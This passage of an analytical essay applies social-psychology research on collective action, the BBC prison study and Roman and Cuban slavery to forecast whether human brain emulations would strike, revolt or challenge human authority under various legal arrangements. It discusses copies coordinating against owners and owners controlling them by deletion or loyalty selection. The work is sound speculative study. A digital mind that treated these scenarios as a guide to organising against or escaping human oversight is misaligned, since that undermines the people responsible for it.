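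*Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity as Moderators of the Relationship* reports a study in several countries of people's willingness to act on behalf of immigrants. Injustice predicted willingness more strongly where honour codes were weaker, and identification predicted it more strongly where people were less concerned with "face", or public reputation. The strength of each motive among emulations might therefore also depend on the culture in which their originals grew up.

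Friendly contact can also weaken protest. Shum et al. (2025) note evidence that direct contact with members of an advantaged group can make disadvantaged people less likely to take collective action, even though positive contact reduces prejudice. Emulations who worked every day with kind human colleagues might be less likely to join a campaign against human privilege.

### When people break the rules

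Anger does not necessarily lead to violence. According to Becker and Tausch, an angry person wants the offender to behave better, which leaves room for reconciliation. Contempt is different because it treats the offender as bad by nature and not worth persuading. Tausch and her colleagues predicted that anger would lead to protest within the rules and contempt to action outside them. They also predicted that people would turn to such action when they thought their group had little power to get its way by ordinary means. They tested these ideas in three surveys:

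- *German students.* The 332 respondents were asked about protests against tuition fees. Contempt for supporters of the fees predicted willingness to use violence, and so did low efficacy. Blocking roads and buildings behaved more like peaceful protest, since anger and high efficacy predicted it.
- *Muslims in India.* Among 156 students, contempt about the disadvantages that Muslims faced predicted support for violence. Low efficacy did not do so reliably.
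- *British Muslims.* The 466 respondents gave their views on British foreign policy. Contempt predicted greater support for violence against both military and civilian targets. People who felt poorly represented in the political system were more supportive of violence against military targets, but not against civilians.

The prediction about contempt therefore held in all three surveys, while the one about low efficacy held only in some cases. Very few of the German students were willing to use violence. Their average willingness was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, and all the measured factors together explained only 7% of the variation in it. The Indian students' average support for violence was much higher, at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, but that survey asked about things like sympathy for some groups' reasons for resorting to violence.

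The 2021 meta-analysis makes the case that low efficacy leads to violence look even weaker. In the 21 samples whose measures included violent action, people with *higher* efficacy were more willing to act. The correlation was 0.31, not far below the 0.37 for non-violent action. But some of these measures mixed violent and peaceful acts, so the result does not rule out that despair leads to violence in particular. An assessor should still not assume that emulations who have lost faith in the courts are about to turn violent, because they could equally well give up.

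Fast emulations may be particularly prone to contempt, because people feel contempt when bad conduct seems permanent and beyond their influence. If a human legislature takes four years to pass a reform, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed waits 4,000 subjective years. It may conclude that humans will never change, even though they are changing at their usual pace. This is an inference, but it gives humans a reason to answer fast emulations' complaints quickly.

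In the British survey, people who felt more contempt were less likely to say they would vote. Emulations who came to despise human institutions might likewise stop sending petitions and bringing lawsuits. An official who counted complaints would then see fewer of them and might think relations were improving.

The authorities can also increase conflict by treating everyone as a threat. Becker and Tausch describe research on crowds in which police treated a mixed group of protesters as uniformly dangerous, and the protesters then united against them. An owner would have an unusually strong reason to make this mistake with copies, because they have the same character, and if one commits sabotage, the others could well do the same. If the owner restricted them all, copies who had no intention of sabotage would share a grievance with the one who did.

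### Whether copies would organise more easily

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that copying could make cooperation much easier. He imagines groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. All copies of a saved mind start with the same motives and loyalties. If they also agree to be deleted before their experiences change them, any number of copies can keep the same aims. Shulman thinks such groups could solve collective action problems even without a legal system.

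Strikes are usually hard to organise because each worker wants the strike to succeed but doesn't want to be among the few who join one that fails. Abrams and Randsley de Moura describe Bert Klandermans's research on Dutch trade unions, which found that workers were more willing to take part if they expected many others to do so. A copy can predict whether other copies will join by asking what it would do itself.

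But that may not make strikes more common. Suppose a strike by 1,000 workers needs at least 600 to join, and each has a 50% chance of joining. The strike has less than a one in a billion chance of success if the workers decide independently, but a 50% chance if they are copies who all decide alike. If each instead has a 70% chance of joining, independent workers are almost certain to succeed, while copies still fail 30% of the time. Copying therefore makes turnout closer to all or nothing, which helps organisers only when support would otherwise fall short.

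In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that even people with identical values can coordinate badly, and that copies who adapt to different tasks may be hard to bring back to a common mind. He accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation could coordinate somewhat more easily. On his view, a walkout by everyone in one job is more plausible than an uprising of all emulations.

Shulman's argument also gives a reason to expect that emulations would not challenge humans. He describes testing copies thoroughly for loyalty and then using them to staff a uniform army, bureaucracy or police force. Whoever chooses which saved mind to copy could therefore choose one that is loyal to humans. Caplan's prediction that emulations would be docile depends on this kind of selection.

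#### What a strike would cost the employer

A strike works by depriving the employer of labour that is hard to replace. But an employer can replace a striking emulation with a saved copy, just as an owner can replace a freed one. Shulman describes such replacement as a way to raise productivity, since an employer could save a worker at its most alert and use a fresh copy for each short task. Replacement would also take away most of the striker's bargaining power.

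The employer would need a saved copy from before the grievance began, because one made yesterday may already share it. If the grievance grew over two subjective years, the employer would lose everything the worker learned on the job in that time. Workers with an old grievance would therefore have more leverage than workers who walked out over something that happened that morning.

At a thousand times human speed, however, a replacement could relearn two years' worth of skills in about eighteen hours. The employer would need to retrain only one copy, which it could then duplicate as often as necessary. Human customers might hardly notice the delay. Customers who were emulations running at that speed would wait two years of their own time, so a strike could do much more harm to an employer that served them.

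The replacement might also refuse to work. Human strikebreakers are usually different people from the strikers, but the replacement is an earlier version of the striker and may react the same way once it learns why the employer is running it. The employer would then have to hide the reason from it or change whatever caused the strike. A free emulation that can forbid anyone to copy it is in a much stronger position, although an employer might still hire from another clan.

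In the collective action model, copying should strengthen identification and, in many cases, weaken efficacy. The loss of efficacy could matter more, since the difficulty of joint action strongly affected the players in Lois and Petkanopoulou's first experiment. Owned emulations might therefore feel great solidarity but rarely strike.

Their attitude to deletion would also matter. Shulman suggests that some emulations might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than waking with no memory of an evening out. An owner could not easily frighten such an emulation by threatening to delete it. But it would also have less reason to object when the owner replaced it, which could make it easier to manage.

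### How humans might respond

Tajfel and Turner expect a dominant group under challenge to defend the existing order, look for new ways to claim superiority, or both. They also mention laboratory games in which white players discriminated more against Black opponents who were more cooperative, and less against those who were more competitive. One suggested explanation is that the white players' liberal values conflicted with their prejudice. Emulations might therefore not win better treatment from humans by being patient and cooperative.

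Teixeira and colleagues studied reactions to protest in ten experiments with 1,349 people from advantaged groups. Participants thought action within the rules was more likely to improve the disadvantaged group's position, and action outside the rules damaged their own group's image more. They saw rule-breaking protesters as blaming them for the inequality.

Participants who identified strongly with the advantaged group had an especially clear preference for protest within the rules. Their support depended more on whether a protest damaged their group's image than on whether it reduced inequality. By inference, humans who are proud of being human might tolerate a lawsuit that would cost them money but be furious at a harmless stunt that made them look like slaveholders. The experiments measured support for protest, not what the advantaged group conceded, so they do not show that protest within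 the rules achieves more.

The wording of a demand may also matter. Teixeira and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which members of an advantaged group gave less support to policies empowering a minority when the minority described its plight in terms of rights than when it described its distress. Talk of rights made them more likely to see the minority's gain as their own loss. Emulations might thus win more sympathy by describing their suffering than by demanding the vote. But the help they receive may keep them dependent, since high-status groups that feel threatened often prefer to give that kind of aid.

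In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson describes asking his undergraduates what kind of future robots they would like. Most seemed to want weak, vulnerable ones that would remain lower in status. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. One class discussion is weak evidence of how humans might see emulations, but these students were ready to take away the rights of a person they knew.

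Some humans could side with the emulations. Agostini and van Zomeren found that identification, injustice, efficacy and morality also predict action by members of advantaged groups on behalf of disadvantaged ones. Humans with strong moral convictions seem the most likely to take such action.

### The argument from interest

An economist might say that this gives too much weight to pride. Emulations who own property need courts to protect it, mostly from other emulations, and would be foolish to wreck those courts to rob humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. Both have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who will respect their property. Hanson argues that humans could have a long and prosperous future if the machines keep the peace with them using the same law that machines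 use among themselves.

This argument requires emulations to have something the law protects, but not to like humans or think the ranking fair. Hanson acknowledges that very unhappy newcomers to a country might revolt, and owned emulations would have little reason to defend a law that gives their labour to somebody else. Emulations with property could also write a law that protected their possessions but not humans'. Hanson's argument is strongest where the same courts and contracts cover both groups, because it would then be hard to remove humans' protection without frightening everyone else.

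Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a related case about AI with human-level abilities and goals that conflict with ours. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. A right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would do more, because they would allow a long series of small, profitable trades. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade far exceed those from war. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and states already have such rights, although they are not human either.

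Salib and Goldstein do not write about emulations, and their argument is harder to apply to fast ones. Suppose emulations could seize human property worth 10, while trade with humans brings them 1 a year. An emulation running at human speed needs ten years of peace to earn as much as it could have taken. One running a thousand times faster has to wait 10,000 subjective years, and might not be willing to. In Hanson's economy, emulations would also find little human labour worth buying, so their trade with humans would mostly consist of renting human-owned land and hardware. Hanson's argument avoids some of this difficulty because emulations would rely on the law every day to deal with each other.

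### Where the two accounts disagree

The arguments from interest and identity often lead to the same forecast. Emulations whose owners take their income and treat them with contempt have reasons of both kinds to resist. To test the arguments separately, an assessor would have to find changes that affect the emulations' resources and status differently.

| Change | Prediction from interest | Prediction from identity |
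|---|---|---|
| Emulations gain property and contract rights, but humans still officially rank them lower | Less conflict | Conflict continues, and may grow because emulations can now pay for a campaign |
| Humans grant equal honours, but no money or legal rights | Little change | Less conflict, at least for a time |
| Both groups' incomes double, and so does the gap between them | Less conflict | Little improvement, or more conflict if emulations compare themselves with humans |
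| A law forbids needless cruelty to emulations | Little change | Depends on whether emulations see it as respect or as the kind of protection given to animals |

The first change matters most for policy. If Salib and Goldstein's argument carries over to emulations, a government could grant them economic rights, withhold the vote and expect a fairly stable peace. Social identity theory gives less reason for confidence, because emulations would still have a demeaning status and the new rights would make them more likely to succeed if they acted together. Both could be partly right if the rights made emulations less inclined to attack humans but much more inclined to sue them.

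The evidence that people give up money for status comes mostly from experiments with small sums, in which nobody risked their livelihood. An emulation that earns 105 and costs 100 to run could not give up a tenth of its income for equality without slowing down or borrowing. One that earns 400 could do so easily. The argument from interest should therefore apply better to the poorest emulations, while disputes about honour are more likely to come from those with money to spare.

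## Combining the judgements into one prediction

A forecaster who has asked emulations about exit, fairness and stability still has to turn their answers into a prediction. Tajfel and Turner did not write out a procedure, but their 1979 chapter implies three questions, which are easiest to ask in this order:

1. *Do the emulations identify with emulations as a group?* If they don't, they have little reason to defend its reputation, and will at most try to improve their own positions.
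2. *Do they believe that an individual can leave?* If they do, expect individual mobility, unless they would not want to leave.
3. *Does the ranking seem fair, and does it seem fixed?* This matters most when leaving is impossible or unwelcome. Expect social competition if the ranking seems unfair and changeable, and social creativity if it seems fair and fixed.

| Identify with the group? | Believe they can leave? | The ranking seems | Most likely response | Guidance in the 1979 chapter |
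|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Anything | Individual mobility | Clear |
| No | No | Anything | Keeping a mental distance from the group, or nothing | None |
| Yes | Yes | Fair and fixed | Individual mobility, at least at first | Clear |
| Yes | Yes | Unfair, changeable or both | Some leave and some compete | Ambiguous |
| Yes | No | Fair and fixed | Social creativity or quiet acceptance | Ambiguous |
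| Yes | No | Fair but changeable | Competition within the rules | Ambiguous |
| Yes | No | Unfair but fixed | Social creativity or resignation, with resentment | Ambiguous |
| Yes | No | Unfair and changeable | Social competition | Clear |

If identification, exit, fairness and stability each have a yes-or-no answer, there are sixteen possible combinations. On this reading, the chapter gives a clear prediction for only six.

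The response is hardest to predict when a group faces strong barriers to leaving and its low rank seems fair and fixed. In Tajfel and Turner's account, such barriers may stimulate social creativity, but that requires reframing a comparison with the higher group, which the low-status group may have stopped making.

Tajfel and Turner are also vague about people who doubt only the legitimacy or only the stability of their rank. They write of "illegitimacy and/or instability", but make a definite prediction only for people who doubt both. They use two football teams as an example of a ranking that is fair but changeable. They give no example of a ranking that is unfair but permanent, which is how some emulations might see their own.

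It is also hard to predict what someone will do if they can leave their group but think the ranking is unjust. Tajfel and Turner allow for people who find individual mobility "undesirable", but do not say why they would. An emulation might refuse its freedom because it would have to leave its clan behind, or it might accept and then send money to the movement.

The forecaster judges identification first only for convenience. Trying to leave a group weakens identification with it, so the forecaster has to judge identification again if a government opens or closes a way out of the group.

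### East Germans after unification

When Germany reunified in 1990, East Germans joined a country in which West Germans were richer and had more prestige. All three strategies were open to them. Martiny, in *Managing One's Group Image*, imagines East Germans hearing that western salaries are still nearly 20% higher. They might demand equal salaries (social competition), try to become West Germans (individual mobility), or reply that easterners are warmer and friendlier (social creativity). East Germans are in one respect a better comparison for emulations than laboratory groups, because many remembered a different social order.

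*Socio-structural characteristics of intergroup relations and identity management strategies* (Mummendey et al., 1999) reports a questionnaire study of 517 people from different regions of East Germany. The study used a path model, a set of equations that estimates how strongly each variable is linked to the next. In this model, beliefs about permeability, legitimacy and stability affect identification, which affects the choice of strategy.

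The results mostly fitted what social identity theory predicts for each belief taken separately. Identification was a powerful mediator, accounting for much of the connection between the beliefs and the strategies. Suppose that emulations who see a way out are less willing to strike because they identify less with other emulations. A public insult to all emulations could then raise identification directly and make a strike more likely, even if the way out stayed open. A forecast based only on whether emulations see a way out would miss this effect.

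The study supports the components of the rule better than it supports the table. It shows that each belief matters on average, but not what happens when the boundary is closed and the ranking is unfair but fixed. The model also assumes the direction of influence. East Germans who already identified strongly with the East may have been quicker to see the ranking as unfair, and questionnaire results would look much the same either way.

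Mummendey found that the theory needed some extension to cover assimilation. One response in the study was to change the categories, as an East German might do by thinking of East and West Germans alike as simply German. An emulation could similarly call itself a person or a citizen and regard the difference between emulations and humans as a technical detail. The rule doesn't cover this response, because the emulation would be neither leaving its group nor fighting for it.

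#### Resentment as a missing question

*Strategies to cope with negative social identity* (Mummendey, Kessler and colleagues, 1999), by the same researchers, again studied East Germans. It compared social identity theory with relative deprivation theory, testing each separately and then both together. Relative deprivation theory explains protest by people's feeling that they have less than they deserve compared with others. In the combined model, feelings of deprivation explained the collective responses, while the social identity variables were related to the individual ones.

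This is awkward for the rule, because its boldest prediction is about collective challenge. The rule may be better at predicting which emulations will try to leave than which will join a collective challenge. This also fits van Zomeren and colleagues' finding that anger and resentment predict collective action better than an unemotional judgement of unfairness does. A forecaster should therefore ask emulations whether the ranking is fair and how angry they are about the gap between what they have and what they think they deserve.

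#### Twelve responses instead of three

Three strategies may also be too few. Working with several colleagues, Blanz (1998), in *Responding to Negative Social Identity*, collected twelve responses from research on social identity and social comparison. The team proposed to sort them by whether they were individual or collective, and by whether they changed behaviour or only thought. For emulations, the four resulting types might look like this:

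- *Individual behaviour:* an emulation buys its freedom.
- *Individual thought:* it decides that it is not a typical emulation.
- *Collective behaviour:* a clan goes on strike.
- *Collective thought:* emulations come to regard "copy" as a compliment.

The researchers then used data from East Germans to see which responses went together. The responses taken from social identity theory formed the expected four clusters, but those taken from social comparison research formed a fifth, and some responses ended up in the wrong cluster. The team concluded that the division between individual and collective responses was better understood as one based on what each response changes in the comparison.

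A forecast for emulations can still use the three strategies as headings, but the survey it is based on should list more specific acts and let respondents describe others. If the survey offered only "leave", "reframe" and "compete", an emulation that had stopped thinking in terms of emulations and humans would have to choose an answer that did not fit.

### Do the judgements work together?

The rule assumes that the judgements have different effects together than alone. Verkuyten and Reijerse (2006) looked for such combined effects outside the laboratory, among Turkish-Dutch and Dutch people, in *Intergroup structure and identity management among ethnic minority and majority groups*. Verkuyten's related study of Turkish-Dutch people, *Groepsidentificaties en intergroepsrelaties onder Turkse Nederlanders*, found that perceived stability, legitimacy, permeability and discrimination all affected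 identification. Most participants identified strongly as Turkish and rather weakly as Dutch, but how Turkish they felt was only weakly related to how Dutch they felt.

An emulation may therefore identify with both emulations and its original's country. A single scale from "emulation" to "human" would hide this, because an emulation that feels attached to both groups and one that feels attached to neither would both choose the middle. Asking about each attachment separately would distinguish them.

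Bettencourt and colleagues' *Status differences and in-group bias* (2001) is a meta-analysis of studies of how far people favour their own group. High-status groups were more biased overall, and perceived stability, legitimacy and permeability each changed the effect of status. They also changed one another's effects, but only when people rated the groups on qualities unrelated to the ranking. On those qualities, low-status groups were as biased as high-status groups when the ranking seemed unfair and changeable and the boundary between groups seemed closed.

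These are the conditions in the last row of the table, so the result partly supports the rule. But when a low-status group favours itself on an unrelated quality, this is closer to social creativity than to social competition. Emulations in this position might insist that they are kinder than humans while saying nothing about who should govern. Also, the studies measured bias, and people can rate their own group highly without acting on its behalf.

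Another meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, covers the link between identifying with a group and defending the social system. The average correlation was 0.19 for high-status groups and 0.12 for middle-status groups, but only 0.01 for low-status groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.06. For low-status groups, identification was positively correlated with defending the system only where the status differences were stable, legitimate or both.

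Strong identification among emulations would therefore not be enough to show whether they were loyal to human institutions. They might be loyal if the ranking seemed fair or fixed, but not otherwise. So even when a survey has shown that emulations are very attached to each other, it is worth asking whether they see the ranking as fair and stable.

Recent tests of single steps in the rule have had mixed results. They include Lois and Petkanopoulou's income experiments and Scheifele and colleagues' study of women and leadership. No one appears to have published a replication of the whole rule since 2020.

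### The BBC prison study

Most studies measure people's beliefs once, but *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) describes one that followed the same people for eight days as their conditions changed. In December 2001, the researchers put 15 men, chosen from 332 applicants, into a purpose-built prison in a London film studio, and the BBC filmed everything. They sorted the men into five groups of three, matched on racism, authoritarianism and support for social dominance, and chose one man from each group at random to be a guard.

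The guards had the keys and better food and beds, and they could punish prisoners in a range of ways, though nobody was allowed to use violence. The experimenters told both groups that they had chosen the guards for their reliability, trustworthiness and initiative. They also said that the selection tests were imperfect, so the guards could promote one deserving prisoner on Day 3.

#### From promotion to revolt

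While promotion was possible, many of the prisoners tried to earn it. They disliked their conditions from the start, but they had no shared identity and no agreement about how to behave. One man who worked hard for promotion explained that the guards got "all the luxuries".

On Day 3 the guards promoted a prisoner, and the experimenters announced there would be no more promotions. Almost immediately, the three men in one cell, two of whom had been working for promotion, concluded that they could improve their position only by changing the system. On Day 4, one of the three threw down his lunch plate and demanded better food, and his cellmates added demands about smoking and a blister. The guards disagreed about how to respond, until one of them gave in over a cigarette to get the prisoners back to their cell.

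Reicher and Haslam had planned to undermine the ranking's legitimacy three days after the promotion by announcing that the guards and prisoners did not differ in the qualities that mattered. They dropped the plan because the prisoners were already in revolt. The guards had been so disorganised that they had discredited their claim to be the better group.

A new prisoner, an experienced trade union official, arrived on Day 5. He suggested that guards and prisoners complain together to the experimenters about the heat, and he set up negotiations between the two groups. The experimenters withdrew him the next day. Late that evening, the men who had started the food protest broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the guards' regime was over.

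#### The collapse of the new order

All but two participants wanted to continue as a self-governing commune. At first they did their chores better than they ever had under the guards. But the men who had led the revolt felt sidelined, and within a day they were plotting against the commune, which had no way to deal with people who broke its rules. On Day 8, one former guard and three former prisoners proposed a new and harsher regime with themselves as guards. The commune's supporters mostly listened in silence. The experimenters ended the study at noon because the ethical rules forbade the force the new guards would have needed.

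Authoritarian attitudes had increased among the participants as a whole, although not among the would-be guards. Reicher and Haslam conclude that people become readier to accept tyranny when their own group has failed to make its preferred order work. This suggests that emulations who overthrow human rule could also struggle to make their own order work, as the commune did. The rule predicts only whether they will challenge humans, not what they will do if they win.

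#### How well the events fit the rule

The prisoners moved from individual effort to collective challenge once they could no longer be promoted, as the rule predicts. The daily questionnaires also showed large changes. Eta squared, a measure of effect size, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for, and Reicher and Haslam counted an effect as strong only above 0.14. Eta squared was 0.22 for the difference between the two groups in how their identification changed, 0.32 for the same comparison of compliance with the guards, and 0.34 for the growth in awareness of cognitive alternatives. These figures come from only 13 men, because the analysis left out the promoted prisoner and the late arrival.

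However, the prisoners' identification began rising on Day 2, before the boundary closed. Closing it may have sped up a change that hunger, boredom and the guards' behaviour had already started.

Reicher and Haslam expected the guards to identify with their privileged group from the beginning, but several were uneasy about having authority and worried about how they would look to others. Humans in charge of emulations might be similarly half-hearted if they expected the public to see what they did. A forecast should therefore account for how firmly humans will defend their position, since it is much easier to challenge people who are not sure they should win.

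The prisoners also revolted against one authority while obeying another. They mostly accepted the heat and bad food as part of a study they had agreed to join, and considered a mutiny against the experimenters only when conditions seemed to go beyond that agreement. An emulation might likewise defy its supervisor but remain loyal to the company that scanned it, so the forecaster has to specify whose authority the forecast is about.

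#### The dispute over the study

The best-known critic was Philip Zimbardo, who ran the Stanford Prison Experiment in 1971 and stopped it after six days because students playing guards had become so abusive to students playing prisoners. In *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Zimbardo (2006) questioned the scientific legitimacy of research that television interests had generated. In *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Zimbardo (2018) objected that every participant knew family and colleagues would watch him on television. He also argued that the researchers diluted the confrontation between the groups by repeatedly interrupting with announcements, tests and a contest for promotion. He thought that if the study showed the power of a situation, it was the power of being on reality television.

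Reicher and Haslam reply that nobody could fake his behaviour and his questionnaire answers for over a week. The cameras were there throughout, so they cannot explain why the prisoners revolted after the promotion or why the men later moved towards tyranny. Reicher and Haslam concede that the cameras made some guards reluctant to use their power, but add that surveillance is common in ordinary life. They answer the objection about strong personalities in the same way, since the man who threw his plate had been working for promotion a few days earlier. In their rejoinder, *Debating the psychology of tyranny* (2006), they accuse Zimbardo of reducing a broad question about tyranny to a narrow one about replicating prison conditions, and of confusing the science with the television programmes.

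The cameras were there throughout, so they cannot explain a change by themselves, but they could have affected how the men reacted to one. Men on television might have been more willing than others to make a scene over lunch once good behaviour no longer had a reward. Reicher and Haslam had the resources for only one prison. They would have needed a second without cameras to rule this out, and a third in which promotion stayed open to separate the effect of ending promotion from the effect of time.

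Times Higher Education's *Re-engaging with the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018) reports that the two sides eventually issued a joint statement in which they regretted their earlier language and called both studies valid but limited. They described them as "one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments", a description McDermott (2019) also reports. The BBC study is therefore good evidence that the sequence can happen, but it does not show how often it would happen.

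### Why the judgements do not stay separate

The table lists the answers as if they were fixed, but a change in one can change the others. In the BBC study, the closed boundary helped to unite the prisoners. Their unity made the guards look incompetent, which made the ranking seem less deserved and easier to change, and this encouraged the prisoners further. A small event could start a similar sequence among emulations, and a forecaster could not predict it from a survey taken the week before. The forecaster can at least ask which answer is most likely to change next and what would follow.

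People also mix strategies. The same emulation may save for its freedom, take pride in its translations and contribute to a legal fund. If a forecast counted each emulation under every strategy it used, the percentages could add up to far more than 100. Forecasters should either predict what each emulation will *mainly* do, or give a separate figure for each activity and state that the categories overlap.

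### Writing the forecast as a mix

A forecast can estimate how many emulations hold each set of beliefs and how emulations with those beliefs will respond, instead of choosing one response for all of them. The numbers below are invented, except the 35% for social creativity in the second row, which is close to the 37% of Hispanic Americans who reframed their position when researchers presented it as lasting and fair.

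| Beliefs | Share of emulations | Mainly mobility | Mainly creativity | Mainly competition | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can leave | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Cannot leave; ranking fair and fixed | 50% | 5% | 35% | 5% | 55% |
| Cannot leave; ranking unfair and changeable | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| **All emulations** | **100%** | **19.5%** | **24.5%** | **18.5%** | **37.5%** |

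Each figure in the bottom row is an average weighted by group size. For competition, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 18.5%. The largest group uses none of the three strategies, a possibility that is easy to forget when working from a list of them.

The prediction also depends strongly on how many emulations believe that the ranking is unfair and changeable. Suppose that a court ruling persuades half of the second group of this, while the law on leaving and everyone's wages stay the same. The groups then make up 30%, 25% and 45% of emulations, and the share who mainly compete rises from 18.5% to about 30%.

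#### How confident to be

The forecaster should give a range around each figure and make it wider where the 1979 chapter gives little guidance. For emulations that doubt both that the ranking is fair and that it is fixed, and that cannot leave their group, a reasonable forecast might be that 40% to 60% will mainly compete. For those that think the ranking is unfair but fixed, the range might be 5% to 50%.

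The number of clans also affects how confident the forecaster should be. Suppose that each clan acts as a unit, all clans are the same size, and each independently has an 18.5% chance of competing. With 1,000 clans, the share of emulations who compete will almost certainly be between 15% and 22%. With ten clans, the share can only be a multiple of 10%, and there is about a 13% chance that nobody will compete. The expected share is 18.5% in both cases, but the forecaster should be much less confident of coming close to it with ten clans.

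The forecast is more useful if it can later be shown to be wrong. An example is "There is an 80% chance that between 5% and 40% of these emulations will join a collective challenge to human authority within twenty subjective years." The forecaster should define in advance what counts as a challenge and count only emulations that exist when the forecast is made, since new copies could change the percentages without anyone changing their mind.

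A record of many such forecasts would show whether the stated confidence was justified, since events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. Forecasts about separate workplaces would build this record faster than forecasts about a whole society, as long as the workplaces did not all employ the same few clans.

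## Predictions for six legal and economic arrangements

To make the six arrangements comparable, the predictions below assume that emulations have human psychology, identify with other emulations, and initially accept that they rank below humans. They also assume that nobody selected minds for docility before copying them.

Every prediction in the table is an inference from research on people and from human history. The percentages give the share of emulations who would mainly try to leave the group, mainly reframe its position, mainly challenge humans together, or do none of these. They are rough judgements, and any of them could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

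| Arrangement | Can an individual leave? | Does the ranking look fair? | Does it look fixed? | Inferred mix (%): leave / reframe / challenge / none | Assumption that matters most | Change of law that would alter the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owned, no alternative in sight | No | To few | Yes | 5 / 20 / 5 / 70 | Emulations cannot see how ownership could end | A court or a foreign country frees some owned emulations |
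| 1. Owned, alternative in sight | No | To few | No | 5 / 10 / 40 / 45 | Emulations think joint action could work | Owners must let emulations buy their freedom |
| 2. Self-purchase | Yes, at a price | To many | Mostly | 55 / 10 / 10 / 25 | Owners keep to the agreed price | Owners may raise the price at any time |
| 3. Debt | About half can | Depends on who agreed to the debt | Mostly | 35 / 15 / 20 / 30 | Half earn well above their running costs | Debts end after a fixed term |
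| 4. Selective admission | Very few | Opinions differ | Mostly | 20 / 15 / 15 / 50 | Emulations think they have a real chance | The government stops admitting anyone |
| 5. Free workers without a vote | In work, not in politics | Opinions differ | No | 35 / 10 / 35 / 20 | Many reject the argument that copying would swamp elections | The government limits copying but still refuses the vote |
| 6. Equal citizenship | Yes, in law | To most | No | 40 / 15 / 20 / 25 | Low wages look like a matter of class, not contempt | All copies of one person must share one vote |

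### Owned emulations

Owned emulations copied from adult volunteers would probably think their position unfair, because they remember having rights. They would also think it permanent, because an owner can pause, delete or restore them at will. The decision rule gives little guidance when a ranking looks unfair but fixed, but Tajfel offers a human example. In 1978, ten years after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, a television interviewer asked an exiled Czech whether any form of the "Prague Spring" could return in the foreseeable future, and he said no. Tajfel argues that people in this position still think the order illegitimate, and that this affects what they do however permanent the order looks. In 1989, the Communist government fell after a few weeks of mass protest.

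Most owned emulations would probably submit, and some would take comfort in craft or in comparing themselves with worse-off copies. Many would switch to open challenge soon after an alternative seemed achievable. A foreign country that freed its emulations might be enough to make it seem so. Tajfel thought the mass media had done much to spread the idea that rigid systems could crack, so an owner who controlled what emulations read could delay the switch. The forecast for challenge after the switch is 40%, the bottom of the range for a ranking that looks closed, unfair and changeable, because saved copies make strikes easier to defeat.

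Fear would explain much of the earlier quiet. López Barja de Quiroga (2012), in *Manumisión y control de esclavos en la antigua Roma*, describes a Roman decree of AD 10. If an owner died without explanation, the authorities executed every slave who lived in the house, which gave slaves a strong reason to inform on each other. An owner of emulations could get a similar effect by threatening to delete every copy of a saboteur.

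Even owners might want some limits on cruelty. The emperor Antoninus Pius told a provincial governor to hear slaves who had fled to an imperial statue and to force their sale if their owner had treated them too harshly. He said this help was in the owners' own interest, which López Barja takes to mean that abuse could drive slaves to desperate acts. A similar right would probably make emulations less likely to revolt, even though they would still be owned.

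### Self-purchase, Rome and Cuba

If emulations could buy their freedom and trusted the price, more than half would probably respond mainly by saving for it. Some slaves in Rome and Cuba could also buy their freedom, so their history provides a partial check on this prediction.

#### Did the hope of freedom prevent revolt in Rome?

The historians of Rome Keith Bradley and Keith Hopkins argued that the hope of manumission, the legal freeing of a slave, kept slaves obedient and hard-working. López Barja disagrees, because most slaves worked in the countryside and knew they had almost no chance of being freed. The Roman writers on farming mention manumission only for women. The slaves who could realistically hope for freedom worked in town houses, close to their owners. López Barja finds a parallel in nineteenth-century Brazil, where owners rarely freed African men, who were the slaves most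 likely to rebel, and more often freed women born in the Americas.

Dari-Mattiacci similarly argues in *Slavery and Freedom* that a wish to prevent revolts cannot explain which slaves Roman owners freed, since those most likely to be freed had valuable skills and little inclination to revolt. But perhaps they had little inclination to revolt *because* they expected to be freed. Comparing household slaves with farm slaves cannot settle this, since owners also treated farm slaves worse.

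An episode from Sicily is more informative, because the same people's prospects changed within a short time. The Greek historian Diodorus describes it in a passage included in Fordham University's *A. Sicily 136-132 BCE*, a collection of ancient texts on Roman slave revolts. According to Diodorus, a rebel army besieged the city of Morgantina during the slave war that began in 104 BC and offered freedom to the slaves inside. Their masters made the same offer to any who helped defend the city. The slaves sided with their masters and fought off the siege. When the Roman governor then cancelled their freedom, most of them deserted to the rebels.

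So a promise of freedom from the existing authorities drew these slaves away from revolt, at least while they believed it. But they may also have thought their masters were more likely to win, and this is evidence from only one city. López Barja adds that a broken promise could be dangerous within a single household. When a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome, in AD 61, Tacitus gave as a motive that Pedanius kept postponing the freedom he had promised. An owner who raised the price of freedom each time an emulation had nearly saved enough to buy it would run a similar risk.

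#### A price that owners could not raise

Under the Cuban legal practice of *coartación*, a slave agreed on a price for freedom with the owner and made a down payment, after which the owner could not raise the price. A lawmaker who wanted self-purchase to keep emulations hopeful might well adopt the same rule.

Coartación worked badly in the nineteenth century. Veeser (2025), in *Wage-Earning Slaves*, reviews a history by Claudia Varella and Manuel Barcia, who conclude that it became "almost without exception, false manumission". Owners made verbal agreements that nobody could later verify, or avoided registering written ones. Slaves who appealed to the authorities often ended up in public shelters, which hired them out and kept the wages they needed to finish paying for their freedom. Varella and Barcia lacked the records to calculate how many succeeded.

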